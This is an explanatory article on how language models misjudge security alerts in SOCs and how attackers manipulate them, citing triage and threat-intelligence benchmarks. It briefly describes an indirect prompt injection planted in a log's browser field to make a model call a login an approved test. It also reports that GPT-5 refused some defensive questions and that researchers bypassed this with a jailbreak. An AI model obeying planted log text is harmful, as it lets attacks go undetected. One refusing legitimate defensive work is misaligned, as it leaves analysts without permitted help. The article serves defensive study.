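# Automation bias and attacker manipulation in security operations centres that use language models

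## Alert triage and where language models enter it

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computers, networks and accounts and responds to attacks. Its work begins with alerts, which are notices from detection tools that some activity may be an attack. An analyst first triages each alert, either closing it as harmless or escalating it for a fuller investigation. Many SOCs now use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for part of this work. These models can read logs, e-mails and reports and answer in ordinary prose.

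The models make mistakes, which do harm when nobody catches them. An analyst can let a wrong answer stand because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking the evidence. Attackers can also cause mistakes on purpose. Much of what a model reads in a SOC comes from the attacker, such as the body of a phishing e-mail or the name of a malicious file. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places text in such material to change what the model does.

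### From detection to closure

Suppose an employee's account signs in from Hamburg at 9:00 and from Singapore at 9:40. A detection rule compares the distance with the elapsed time and raises what practitioners call an "impossible traveler" alert. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees that already uses a language model to triage these alerts.

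An analyst picks the alert from a queue and searches the SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs from across the organisation. The analyst checks whether the account has signed in from Singapore before, whether the second login came from a known device and passed the second authentication step, and what the account did next. The analyst then adds context that the login records lack, a step called enrichment: who owns the account, which network the Singapore address belongs to, and whether threat intelligence (reports and data on attackers, their tools and their methods) links the address to earlier attacks.

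If the address belongs to a server that the company uses to route its remote staff's traffic, the analyst closes the alert. If the login came from an unknown device and the account then began forwarding its mail to an outside address, the analyst escalates the alert, and a colleague may lock the account during the investigation.

A false alarm labels harmless activity as malicious and wastes analysts' time. In a false dismissal, a real attack is judged benign and the alert is closed. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may get no further review, in which case the attack continues undetected.

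SOCs usually sort analysts into tiers, as *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes. Tier 1 analysts, who tend to be the least experienced, triage alerts. Tier 2 analysts investigate what Tier 1 escalates, and Tier 3 analysts handle major incidents and search for attackers whom no alert has revealed. More experienced analysts can therefore correct a wrong escalation, but they usually do not see the alerts that Tier 1 wrongly closes.

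### Why most alerts are harmless

Engineers write many detection rules broadly because narrow rules miss attacks, but broad rules also fire on ordinary work. A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matches a suspicious pattern although the activity has a legitimate explanation, such as a warning about an outdated version of Java that the organisation knowingly keeps for an old system. An analyst needs to know the organisation to recognise that such an alert does not matter. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 practitioners, who attributed most of their so-called false positives to benign triggers.

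The best count comes from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, in which Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts that the SOC of a US supercomputing centre received between 2018 and 2022. The centre's monitoring tool produced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day for a team of nine. About 49% were benign triggers and at least 27% came from attacks that failed. Only 0.01% were connected to a successful attack.

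Other published volumes are far lower. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that enterprises receive more than 3,000 alerts a day, while *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) gives a median of roughly 100. Part of the gap is probably because the sources count different things. The supercomputing centre's figure covers raw output from one tool, including some alerts that an automatic system handled alone, whereas a smaller organisation may count only the alerts that reach a person.

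When attacks are this rare, even an accurate triage tool can be wrong about most of the alerts it flags. Suppose that ten of 100,000 alerts (0.01%) belong to successful attacks, and that a tool recognises 99% of those ten but also labels 1% of the other alerts as malicious. It will flag about ten alerts correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so roughly 99% of the alerts it flags will be false alarms. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) traces this argument to Axelsson's work on the base-rate fallacy, the error of judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring the rarity of what it detects.

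Someone who closed all 100,000 alerts unread would be right 99.99% of the time but would miss every attack. An analyst who handles 100 alerts a day would see one from a successful attack every 100 days on average. In practice these alerts come in clusters, because one intrusion can set off many. A single compromise at the supercomputing centre in November 2021 produced more than 1,000 alerts, and the centre recorded only 11 successful attacks in about four years. An analyst can therefore work for months and see only harmless alerts and failed attempts, and during that time a tool that always answered "benign" would have a nearly perfect record.

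The 0.01% figure describes one research institution with an unusually open network, and Yang and colleagues warn against generalising from it. The share of real attacks should be higher in queues that software has already filtered, but it would have to be far higher before analysts stopped expecting alerts to be harmless. Analysts already relied on machine labels before language models arrived. Ndichu and colleagues report that analysts facing a steady stream of unimportant alerts skim by severity, suppress whole classes of alert and rely too heavily on the severity scores their tools assign.

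### Four roles for a language model

A security operations centre can use a language model at four points in handling the Singapore login, and these points differ in how much of the evidence the analyst still sees.

**Answering questions.** The analyst runs the investigation and asks an assistant for help, for example to explain an unfamiliar command or to write a SIEM search. According to *REFINE* (2026), a study by Singh and colleagues found that analysts use language models mainly to understand material and seldom to decide triage. The analyst still has the alert and the logs, and can compare the assistant's answer with them. Searches are harder to check, because the analyst sees only the records that the model's query returns, and an analyst who cannot read the query language has no easy way to tell whether it covered the right data. One security chief told Thurner and colleagues that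 automatic query writing was helpful because "I don't need any technical knowledge". Other interviewees said that general-purpose models often got the queries wrong.

**Summarising evidence.** The model condenses the login history, device records and mail settings into a paragraph. It can also summarise threat intelligence, a use that almost all of Thurner's 25 interviewees found helpful. The original records remain in the SIEM, but the analyst has to open them. A careful reader may question an invented detail, but cannot tell from the summary alone that it leaves out the new mail-forwarding rule.

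**Proposing a verdict.** The assistant labels the alert malicious, benign or uncertain, usually with reasons, and the analyst decides. All the evidence is still available, but the analyst now has an answer before finishing (or starting) the investigation and can agree with it in a few seconds. Most of Thurner's interviewees preferred this kind of assistance to full automation.

**Closing alerts.** A triage agent uses its own tools to investigate an alert, reaches a verdict and may act on it. Microsoft sells one as part of its Defender security product. When a supported alert appears, the agent assigns it to itself and examines the evidence. It resolves alerts that it classifies as false positives and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it classifies the alert as malicious. The agent is generally available for e-mails that employees report as suspicious, and in preview for cloud alerts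 and some identity alerts, including those for password spraying (trying a few common passwords against many accounts).

Microsoft's agent tags each incident it handles, explains its verdict in prose and shows the steps that led to it. Analysts can review this and change the classification, but only if they open an incident that is already resolved. Microsoft reports that in most organisations more than 90% of the e-mails employees submit are false positives, so an accurate agent would spare analysts from reading about nine in ten of them. Analysts would then spend their time on the alerts the agent called malicious and would no longer read the ones it dismissed, including those it dismissed wrongly.

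### The errors and their names

A hallucination is a claim that a model states as fact but that its evidence does not support. In the login case, the model might write that the user confirmed the Singapore login by telephone when no record mentions a call. This can happen without an attacker. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants text in the data the model reads, and a single line can be enough. Logs of web logins usually include a line, sent by the visitor's machine, that identifies the browser. An attacker can replace it with a sentence telling the model that the login is an approved test. Thurner and colleagues left prompt injection out of the list of risks they put to their interviewees, but the interviewees kept raising it.

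Research on automation bias distinguishes errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, from errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice despite contradictory evidence. A false dismissal can lead to either error, depending on the model's role, and the result for the attacker is the same. If a triage agent closes the Singapore alert and no analyst ever looks, the SOC has made an error of omission. If an assistant proposes "benign" and the analyst agrees despite the unknown device in the logs, the analyst has made an error of commission.

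### How many SOCs use these tools

The most detailed recent figures come from two surveys by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. In *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, Bromiley (2026) reports that 78% of 536 security and IT professionals said their organisation actively uses AI in its cybersecurity strategy, up from 50% a year earlier. This is not an adoption rate for SOCs, because only 10% of the respondents were SOC analysts and every respondent's organisation was already using AI or planning to. Bromiley also works for Prophet Security, which sells AI tools for SOCs.

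In the survey, 56% of respondents said their teams use generative AI to analyse logs, 51% to explain threats and 40% to write incident reports, all of which fit the first two roles. Fewer trusted AI to make decisions, with 37% expressing confidence in AI triage without human involvement and 30% in AI confirmation that a threat is real. Among organisations using AI, 7% described their deployment as fully autonomous, with very little oversight.

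About two-thirds of respondents said that an AI security tool had misled their team at least once in the past year, and 9% said this had happened more than 20 times. Respondents were counting from memory, and there is no record of how often the tools were right. The counts also leave out mistakes that nobody noticed, so a team that never checked its tools' output could truthfully have answered "never".

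In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) surveyed a more relevant group, 444 people working in monitoring or security operations. Of these respondents, 79% reported using AI or machine-learning tools, which include older software as well as language models. Only 36% of respondents had made the tools a defined part of SOC operations. Another 43% used them outside any defined workflow, which Crowley says often means there is no organised way of checking the output.

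Surveys by companies that sell AI for SOCs give figures close to the lower number. Kohgadai reports that 40% of 250 security leaders and practitioners run AI in their SOC, and another 56% are evaluating or piloting it. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) describes a survey by the vendor Dropzone AI in which 39% had the technology in full production. The questions and samples differ too much for the agreement to prove anything, but about 40% is a fairer estimate of organised use in SOCs than the headline figures of almost 80%.

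### Three rates to keep apart

The harm a model's mistakes do in a SOC depends on how often the model is wrong without interference, how often an attacker can make it wrong by planting text, and the acceptance rate, which is the share of the model's wrong verdicts that analysts let stand.

The number of attack alerts a SOC misses depends on how often the assistant wrongly dismisses them and how often analysts accept those dismissals. In a hypothetical SOC where the assistant wrongly dismisses 10 of every 100 attack alerts and analysts accept 60% of those verdicts, the SOC misses six. If an attacker plants text that raises the wrong dismissals to 50, the SOC misses 30 at the same acceptance rate. If a triage agent closes the alerts itself and nobody reviews them, the acceptance rate is in effect 100%, and the SOC misses all 50.

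Multiplying a model's error rate from one experiment by analysts' acceptance rate from another gives a figure that no one has observed in a working SOC. The calculation also assumes that analysts accept an error planted by an attacker as readily as an ordinary one. They might accept it more readily, since an attacker who can dictate the model's verdict may also be able to dictate a convincing reason for it.

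## How models misjudge alerts and incidents without an attacker's help

A triage agent that investigates the Singapore login chooses what to search for, retrieves the matching records, weighs them and writes a verdict with its reasons. A mistake at any of these steps can cause a false dismissal, even when no attacker has planted text in the logs. Early mistakes are the hardest to correct because the later steps use only what the agent has already found.

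The most detailed evidence on these mistakes comes from ALERT-BENCH, a test that Tsegai and colleagues published in October 2026. They replayed four days of recorded logs through a working SIEM and selected 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 from attacks and 1,022 from ordinary activity. For each one, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (the April 2025 version) had to choose what to look up and then escalate or dismiss the alert.

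The researchers compared five common ways of organising such an investigation. In the simplest, Direct-Prompt, the model makes up to three searches and then answers. In ReAct, it reasons about what to search for next after each result. Self-Consistency runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and revises its own answer. In Chain-of-Verification, it writes and answers questions to check its answer before revising it.

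All five methods dismissed many of the attacks. Direct-Prompt dismissed the fewest, at 40.4%, while Chain-of-Verification dismissed 70.2%. Attacks made up 18% of the sample, so a perfect agent would have sent at least that share of alerts to analysts, but the five methods sent only between 8.5% and 14.0%. A SOC that judged the methods by how much work they saved would have ranked Self-Consistency first because it sent the fewest alerts, even though it dismissed 54.2% of the attacks.

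### Choosing what to search for

An agent can miss evidence in the logs because its query does not match it. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* from SIABench, a set of exercises for language models that they published in March 2026. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to search a copy of a computer's memory for a web address that an attacker had visited. When the question mentioned a PHP file, a common type of web page, the model searched for ".php" and found the address. When the question asked only about an address "pointing to a file", the model limited its search to programs and compressed archives, such as .exe or .zip files. The search returned only system files, and the model stopped searching and reported no conclusive evidence.

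SIABench contains 25 incidents with 229 questions, drawn from platforms that train junior analysts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered an average of 82% of the questions in each incident, and GPT-5 answered 81%. Older or smaller models did worse: Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 71%, GPT-4o 58%, DeepSeek-Reasoner 49%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 42%, o3-mini 41% and GPT-4o-mini 33%. Three versions of Llama 3.1 scored between 7% and 23%. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question correctly in only eight of the 25 incidents.

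Models fail partly because early errors carry forward. A model that fails to extract a malicious PDF from a recording of network traffic cannot answer later questions about what the PDF does. Such errors were the leading cause of failure for both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, followed by faulty commands. Other models stopped at an obvious keyword, repeated the same command or made up an answer.

The newer models also failed in a less visible way. GPT-4o gave up on 26% of the questions, which would at least show an analyst that the work was unfinished. GPT-5 gave up on fewer than 1% but answered 15% wrongly, and wrong answers made up about three-quarters of its failures.

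### When a search returns nothing

An empty result shows only that the search matched no records. Suppose the agent checks whether the Singapore account changed its mail settings, but searches only the half hour before the alert. The search returns nothing if the attacker added a forwarding rule twenty minutes after the alert, if the agent misspelled the account name, or if the SIEM does not collect mail logs. The agent would see the same empty result for an innocent employee.

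Records of real attacks also go missing. *SherAgent* (2026), which describes an investigation tool, lists the causes: collection software fails, filters discard or merge entries, the logging is too coarse, and attackers interfere with the evidence. In one of its cases, a program copied a file from a shared folder, but the log had no entry for reading that file.

In ALERT-BENCH, false dismissals were more common when searches returned no records. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. The figures were 96.2% and 37.6% for Self-Refine, and 80.0% and 27.6% for Direct-Prompt. Across all five methods, 211 of the 602 false dismissals followed investigations that retrieved nothing.

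More searching did not reliably help. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. Each additional search could come back empty, and each empty result tended to make the model more likely to close the alert.

These figures are correlations, and attacks that leave few traces might be harder to recognise for other reasons. However, AIDA, a method that Tsegai and colleagues built later in the same study, retrieved at least one record for each of the 225 attack alerts, although sometimes what it found may have been little more than the alert itself. Records therefore existed in every case, and the five earlier methods often retrieved none because of what they searched for.

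The habit of dismissing alerts when searches find no records is easy to overlook because it usually produces the right answer. Investigations that found no records led to 937 correct dismissals and 211 false ones. About 18% of the alerts dismissed this way were therefore attacks, almost exactly the share of attacks in the whole sample, which means the empty searches gave the model almost no evidence about whether an alert was harmless. Attacks are far rarer in a real queue, so the same habit would almost always produce the right answer there.

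A sounder rule is to record why evidence is missing. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes separate labels for a search that worked but matched nothing, a search that failed, and data that is out of date. If a required item is missing for any of these reasons, the agent must name it and either withhold its conclusion or pass the case to a person. A search that matched nothing can count as evidence of absence only if the source covers the activity being searched for. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) adds that a shortened list of results cannot establish absence either. An agent that sees only the first 20 matches could miss relevant activity in the rest.

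Most tests do not check whether a model's dismissal of an alert is supported by evidence. ALERT-BENCH scores the final decision, so a lucky dismissal counts as much as a well-supported one. *GroundEval* (2026), a test for agents that search company records, is stricter. An agent that correctly answers that something did not happen must also have looked where the evidence would have been.

### Weighing the records

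Models do much better when they are given the relevant evidence. In a separate part of SIABench, Jajodia and colleagues asked four models to decide whether each of 135 network alerts was real, and gave them a short recording of the traffic around each alert.

| Model | Attacks dismissed (of 55) | Harmless alerts called attacks (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 |
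| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 34 |

GPT-5 dismissed about 5% of the attacks here, while GPT-4.1 dismissed at least 40% in ALERT-BENCH. The models and the attacks differ, so the gap can't be attributed to searching alone. But it suggests that a good score on prepared evidence is a poor guide to how an agent will perform when it must find the evidence itself. GPT-5 also flagged some of SIABench's defensive questions as violations of its usage policy. The researchers got around this with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards, but a SOC would be unwise to rely on one.

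Models can still misread records they have retrieved. In a port scan, one computer tries many of another's ports (the numbered channels through which it accepts connections) to see which are open. When the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini which address was responsible for a scan, it looked at the total traffic between two computers and named the target. When they instead asked whether the same traffic showed any evidence of a scan and, if so, who was responsible, the model counted connections to each port and named the right computer.

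In ALERT-BENCH, asking a model to check its own work introduced more errors than it corrected. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. In 74 of the 95 cases, the model had found no new record and had only reinterpreted what it already had. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 decisions and made 132 correct ones wrong. Its review changed 79 escalations to dismissals and reduced the number of attacks caught from 121 to 67.

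Majority voting has a different weakness, because it discards an attack that only one of three investigations recognises. In April 2026 results from *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations*, GPT-4o-mini alone caught 79% of threats in SIEM data, but a vote between it, Gemma 3n and Llama 3.3 70B caught 71%. The vote also reduced the share of harmless activity labelled as a threat from 15% to 12%.

A SOC that cared more about missed attacks could escalate every alert that at least one investigation flagged. In ALERT-BENCH, applying this rule across the five methods would have caught 199 of the 225 attacks and missed the 26 (about 12%) that all five dismissed. Twenty of those 26 came from an automated search for weaknesses in WordPress, a widely used program for running websites. The rule would also have escalated 143 harmless alerts, and analysts would have had to read 27% of the queue in total.

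### Reaching a verdict

Before writing a verdict, an agent must decide whether it has enough evidence. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, April 2026), a Norwegian study, tested this with two half-hour sets of logs from the same web server, one recorded during an attack and the other when no attack was under way. In both cases the alert text was only "Suspicious behaviour".

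In the basic version of the test, the model received this alert and an overview of the network monitoring logs, with event counts and the most active addresses. In the full workflow, the model first chose from a set of prepared database queries and had to run a keyword search through the server's text logs. It then summarised the results and gave a verdict, and it could go back once for more evidence. The researchers ran each combination 100 times.

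| Model | Attack, overview only | Attack, full workflow | No attack, full workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100 uncertain | 100 malicious | 100 uncertain |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 99 uncertain, 1 benign | 94 malicious, 6 uncertain | 89 benign, 10 uncertain, 1 malicious |
| Qwen3 30B | 65 uncertain, 35 benign | 95 malicious, 3 benign, 2 uncertain | 85 benign, 14 uncertain, 1 malicious |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 benign | 81 malicious, 15 uncertain, 4 benign | 52 benign, 48 uncertain |

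The overview left out the text logs, where one example investigation found 286 failed logins for a single user. "Uncertain" was therefore a reasonable verdict without the workflow, and GPT-5-mini and Claude 3 Haiku almost always gave it. Eilertsen and colleagues write that all the models called the attack benign at this stage, but their counts show this only for Gemma and about a third of Qwen's runs. Gemma also answered "benign" every time there was no attack, so its verdict did not indicate whether an attack had occurred.

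With the workflow, all four models usually recognised the attack. GPT-5-mini never gave a wrong verdict, but it called every harmless run uncertain, so an analyst would still have had to read all of those alerts.

The 100 runs measured how consistent each model was on one attack and one quiet period, so they are weak evidence about other attacks. The instructions also listed repeated login failures as something to look for, which was a strong hint in this case.

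### How AIDA reduced the false dismissals

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA to correct the failures they had seen in ALERT-BENCH. It uses the same language model in three roles, alongside an ordinary program. The Strategist decides what to look up and proposes a verdict. The program runs the searches and logs whether each one returned records, matched nothing or failed. The Adversary sees the evidence and the proposed verdict, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. The Judge then decides the verdict or orders another round of searching. The Judge can dismiss an alert only if there is evidence of a harmless explanation or the search was sufficiently complete.

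On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same GPT-4.1 model, AIDA dismissed seven attacks, or 3.1% of them. It escalated 23 of the 26 attacks that every earlier method had missed. It sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, more than any earlier method, but only about 12 of those alerts were harmless. It cost about 11 cents per alert, compared with less than 2 cents for the cheapest earlier method.

The debate between the roles does not explain the drop in false dismissals. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly dismissing a harmless alert that the Strategist would have escalated. It never caught an attack that the Strategist had missed, and it never ordered a second round. In a smaller test on 300 of the alerts, the Strategist working alone caught 92.6% of the attacks, the same share as the full system, while processing less than a fifth as much text.

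The Strategist's instructions are a more likely explanation. They tell the model to try other searches when the first ones return little, and not to treat a lack of related events as evidence that an alert is benign. They also warn that the alert text may be the only sign of a scanning attack. This advice suited the test well, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from scans of a website. The researchers had also used 170 other alerts from the same four days to adjust the instructions.

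The sample was easier than it looks because those 220 attack alerts all came from two detection rules for web-server errors, and neither rule produced a harmless alert. A filter that escalated everything from these two rules would have missed only five attacks and raised no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. Real triage is harder because the same rule often fires on both attacks and ordinary work.

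On a second recording, which had more varied attacks, AIDA caught 95% of the attacks among the 337 alerts and missed one. For the missed attack, the Strategist searched for a web path that appeared only once and found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge had the same incomplete evidence and agreed with the dismissal.

AIDA's results also depend on the model. On the 300-alert sample, the small Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1, while the much larger GPT-OSS 120B dismissed 39% of the attacks with the same method.

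### Results from newer models

The most recent results come from *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026), a test that the vendor Legion Security published in November 2026. It hides 74 types of attack in the logs of simulated companies. One company has more than 300 employees and 600,000 logged events, some of them harmless but designed to look suspicious, such as logins from business trips. The agent receives a brief alert and must work out what happened.

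Agents using GPT-5.5 reached 91% to 96% of the conclusions that a competent investigator should reach. They also found 82% to 88% of the indicators of compromise (the addresses, domains and links that the attacker used). But only 61% to 72% of the indicators they reported belonged to the attack. A SOC that blocked every address on such a list would cut off some legitimate services. Four other models, each tested with fewer runs, had the same problem. When they searched freely, 75% of the indicators reported by GPT-5.6 Terra were correct, compared with 71% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 56% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The developers of all five models have since released newer ones.

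The agents did worst on attacks in which no single record looks wrong. In one type, an attacker sends ordinary-looking e-mails over several weeks to redirect an invoice payment. Agents reached between 38% and 75% of the expected conclusions, typically noticing the first suspicious event but not what followed. They also struggled to recognise theft by employees who copied large numbers of files before resigning, because these employees used their own passwords and had permission to open the files. To recognise it, an agent has to compare the employee's activity with what is normal for that person.

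Every case in LEGION is a real attack, so the test does not measure how often these newer models would dismiss one. It does show that they find much of the evidence when they know they are investigating an attack, but in triage they have to decide whether there is an attack at all.

### Errors and omissions in summaries

Models also write the summaries that other people read after an investigation. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) tested such summaries with 18 security analysts at Google between July and December 2024. Gemini 1.5 Flash used the investigators' notes to summarise 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023. Analysts compared each summary with one that a colleague had written at the time, without being told which was which.

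In 211 comparisons, the analysts preferred the human summary 61% of the time. They reported missing details in 35% of the model's summaries and factual errors in 42%. One summary implied that malware had been blocked before it ran, although its first stage had run. Another included a claim, found nowhere in the notes, that a project's owner was working to improve security. The model also left out that investigators had found no sign of anyone using an exposed key, which readers need to know to judge how serious the incident was.

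The human summaries also left out details. In 41% of comparisons, the analysts credited the model with including relevant details, many of which were missing from the human version. However, they found factual errors in only 4% of the human summaries. Some of the model's omissions probably came from its instructions, which asked for two or three sentences without technical words.

Omissions are harder to notice than false statements because the reader has no claim to check. An analyst can look for a record of an invented telephone call, but a summary that omits the mail-forwarding rule gives them no reason to check the mail settings. To find the omission, they have to go through the original records, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. The analysts in the Google study had the full notes and a second summary to compare with the first, so they were unusually well placed to spot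 what was missing.

An agent's reasons for a verdict can also match the logs in every detail but omit the decisive record because the agent never retrieved it. An analyst who checks only the records the agent cites will find no mistake.

In the next part of the study, analysts edited the model's drafts with the investigation notes at hand. They corrected at least one factual error in 59% of 75 drafts, and half of the drafts needed changes to 27% or more of their text. Editing took an average of 250 seconds and writing from scratch took 310, but the difference was not statistically significant.

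Two other analysts then compared the edited summaries with the original human ones. They preferred the edited version in 77% of 150 comparisons and the original in 11%, and rated the rest about equal. This is good evidence that correcting a model's draft can produce a summary that experts like, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from the model. The originals were written during daily work, perhaps in a hurry, while the edited versions came from an experiment that asked analysts to write good summaries. A fairer comparison would have used the summaries that participants wrote from scratch in the same experiment. The raters also chose the better text without counting the remaining errors.

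One participant saw a disadvantage in starting from a draft at all. The analyst said that writing a summary "forces me to zoom out of the details of a case" and check that the investigation has followed every lead. An analyst who only corrects the model's sentences may skip that check, which is one of the few chances to notice that something is missing.

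## Invented and planted attributions in threat intelligence

An attribution is the claim that a particular group or state carried out an attack. SOC analysts seldom work out attributions themselves and usually take them from threat intelligence, now often from a model's summary of it. In the Singapore case, an analyst might ask an assistant whether anyone has linked the address to earlier attacks, and the assistant might name a group.

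The group named in an attribution affects what the SOC does next. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a healthcare network whose computers contact domains associated with QakBot, a family of malware. The security team connects the domains to a group called TA577. It expects that group's usual next steps, which end in ransomware (malware that locks files until the victim pays), and chooses which servers to patch first. If another group is responsible, the team may prepare for the wrong attack.

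### How investigators identify an attacker

To attribute an attack, investigators compare it with earlier ones whose perpetrators they think they know. They look at the attacker's infrastructure (servers, addresses and domains), the code of any malware, the attacker's methods, and the likely motive, which they infer from the choice of victim and what the attacker took or destroyed. The attacker's language and working hours can also help.

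All of these clues can mislead. Two unrelated groups may rent the same server a few months apart, or one may route its traffic through a machine that the other has already broken into. Malware authors reuse each other's code, and much of it is public. Attackers can also learn to imitate a group's methods from detailed reports on how it works. Motive is weak evidence on its own, since several states and many criminals may have reasons to attack the same bank.

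Several matching clues make a stronger case only if they are independent. An attacker who copies a group's code can also pick a victim the group would plausibly attack. Careful investigators therefore hedge, writing that a server "overlaps with" a group's infrastructure or that they have low confidence in the link.

### What a summary can do to an attribution

Suppose the assistant finds three reports that mention the Singapore address. One links it to Group A with low confidence. Another describes an attack from the address without attributing it. The third says that Group B used it two years ago. A faithful summary would give the tentative link to Group A and the old link to Group B, and add that nobody has identified the current user.

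The model might instead write that Group A used the address, leaving out only the word "may". The analyst would then read a guess as a fact.

The model might also confuse the groups' names. Security companies name groups independently, so their names do not correspond one to one. In a public collection of reports on 86 groups, Qian (2026, *From Unreliable to Usable*) found 26 aliases that each belong to more than one group. "Winnti Group", for example, overlaps with APT41. A model can blame one group for another's attacks if it treats overlapping names as identical, or count one group as two if it treats them as unrelated. Meng and colleagues give an example in which conflicting reports about one incident led an agent to link it to both TA577 and TA551.

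The model might also name a group that none of the reports mentions, and still be right. Five reports in Qian's collection are about the Gamaredon group but call its attacks "Operation Armageddon" and never use the group's name, so a model that answers "Gamaredon" has correctly recalled it from training. But an analyst cannot tell from those reports whether the model recalled the name or made it up.

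### How often models name the wrong group

*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested three 2024 models on 350 real reports about attacks between 2008 and 2020. The reports averaged about 3,000 words, while earlier tests mostly used single sentences or short paragraphs. The models had to name the group responsible and identify the campaign by giving both the group and the date its attacks began. In a separate task, they received a group's name and description and had to give its country of origin.

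| Model | Correct group | Correct group and start date | Correct country |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 72% | 70% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89% | 77% | 73% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 89% | 74% | 78% |

The models got the group wrong in roughly one report in eight or nine, and the country wrong for about a quarter of the groups. Adding solved examples to the prompt lowered GPT-4o's score on the country task to 56% and Mistral's to 64%. The models' confidence was also unreliable. On the country task, GPT-4o's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points, and by 38 points when the prompt included examples.

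Mezzi and colleagues suspect that the models confuse a report's main subject with its background, since a report on one group often mentions others that have used the same technique. Qian's results, published in October 2026, support this explanation. Qian gave newer models the same collection and asked them to list the groups, software vulnerabilities and attack techniques involved in each incident. Two low-cost models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, found the right group at least 96% of the time, but only 34% and 28% of the group names they listed were correct. The more expensive GPT-6.1-Sol did about as well as DeepSeek on groups. Qian counted every extra name as an error, so these figures cannot be compared with those in the table.

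Qian then had other language models label a sample of 360 answers to find out what had gone wrong. Based on those labels, an estimated 66% of the errors were things the report mentioned only as background, another 20% were relevant to the incident but missing from the answer key, and only 1.2% had no basis in the report.

Models therefore rarely seem to invent names when they extract them from a document. They more often attach a real name to the wrong attack, which is harder for an analyst to catch. Unlike an invented name, a misplaced one turns up when the analyst searches the report, so the analyst has to read the surrounding text to see that it refers to something else.

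Models may invent more when they write at length. In *DeepFaith*, Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026) found that the share of unsupported claims in model-written incident reports fell from 32% to 8% when their system tied the text to recorded evidence. These figures cover claims of every kind, not only attributions.

### When no report names the attacker

Naming an attacker from a description of the attack is a different task from finding a name in a report. According to *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026), the threat-intelligence benchmark CTIBench includes the first task, in which models must attribute an incident to a group or malware family. A successor, AthenaBench, draws new questions from live databases.

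In *CyLens* (2025), GPT-4o named the right attacker only 40% of the time. Some failures are debatable. In one, the expected answer was Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, but OpenAI's o1 model wrote "outside attacker". That answer is vague, but it would do less harm in a SOC than a confident wrong name.

Meng and colleagues combined CTIBench with three other test sets and real threat data. GPT-5 linked attacks to the right group 89% of the time, while seven other general-purpose models scored between 53% and 87%. The questions differed from those in *CyLens*, so the rise from 40% to 89% may not all reflect progress. The models were weaker at recognising false flags, which are clues planted to frame someone else. GPT-5 did best with an F1 score of 0.68, where 1 means finding every false flag and raising no false alarms, and the other seven scored between 0.44 and 0.67. GPT-5 is more than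 a year old, and newer models may do better.

A model that does not know who carried out an attack can say so or guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures the tendency to guess with AA-Omniscience, a general-knowledge test on which models can decline to answer. The "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly that it guessed wrongly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

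These figures show that leading models differ widely in how often they decline to answer rather than give a wrong answer. A SOC could test this on its own questions before choosing a model. The figures do not measure how often models invent attributions, because the test covers many subjects and models answer it from memory, whereas an assistant in a SOC usually has reports to read.

### The Olympic Destroyer false flag

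The errors so far have been accidental, but attackers also plant false clues. On 9 February 2018, malware later named Olympic Destroyer hit the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It paralysed computer systems shortly before the opening ceremony and shut down display monitors, according to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018).

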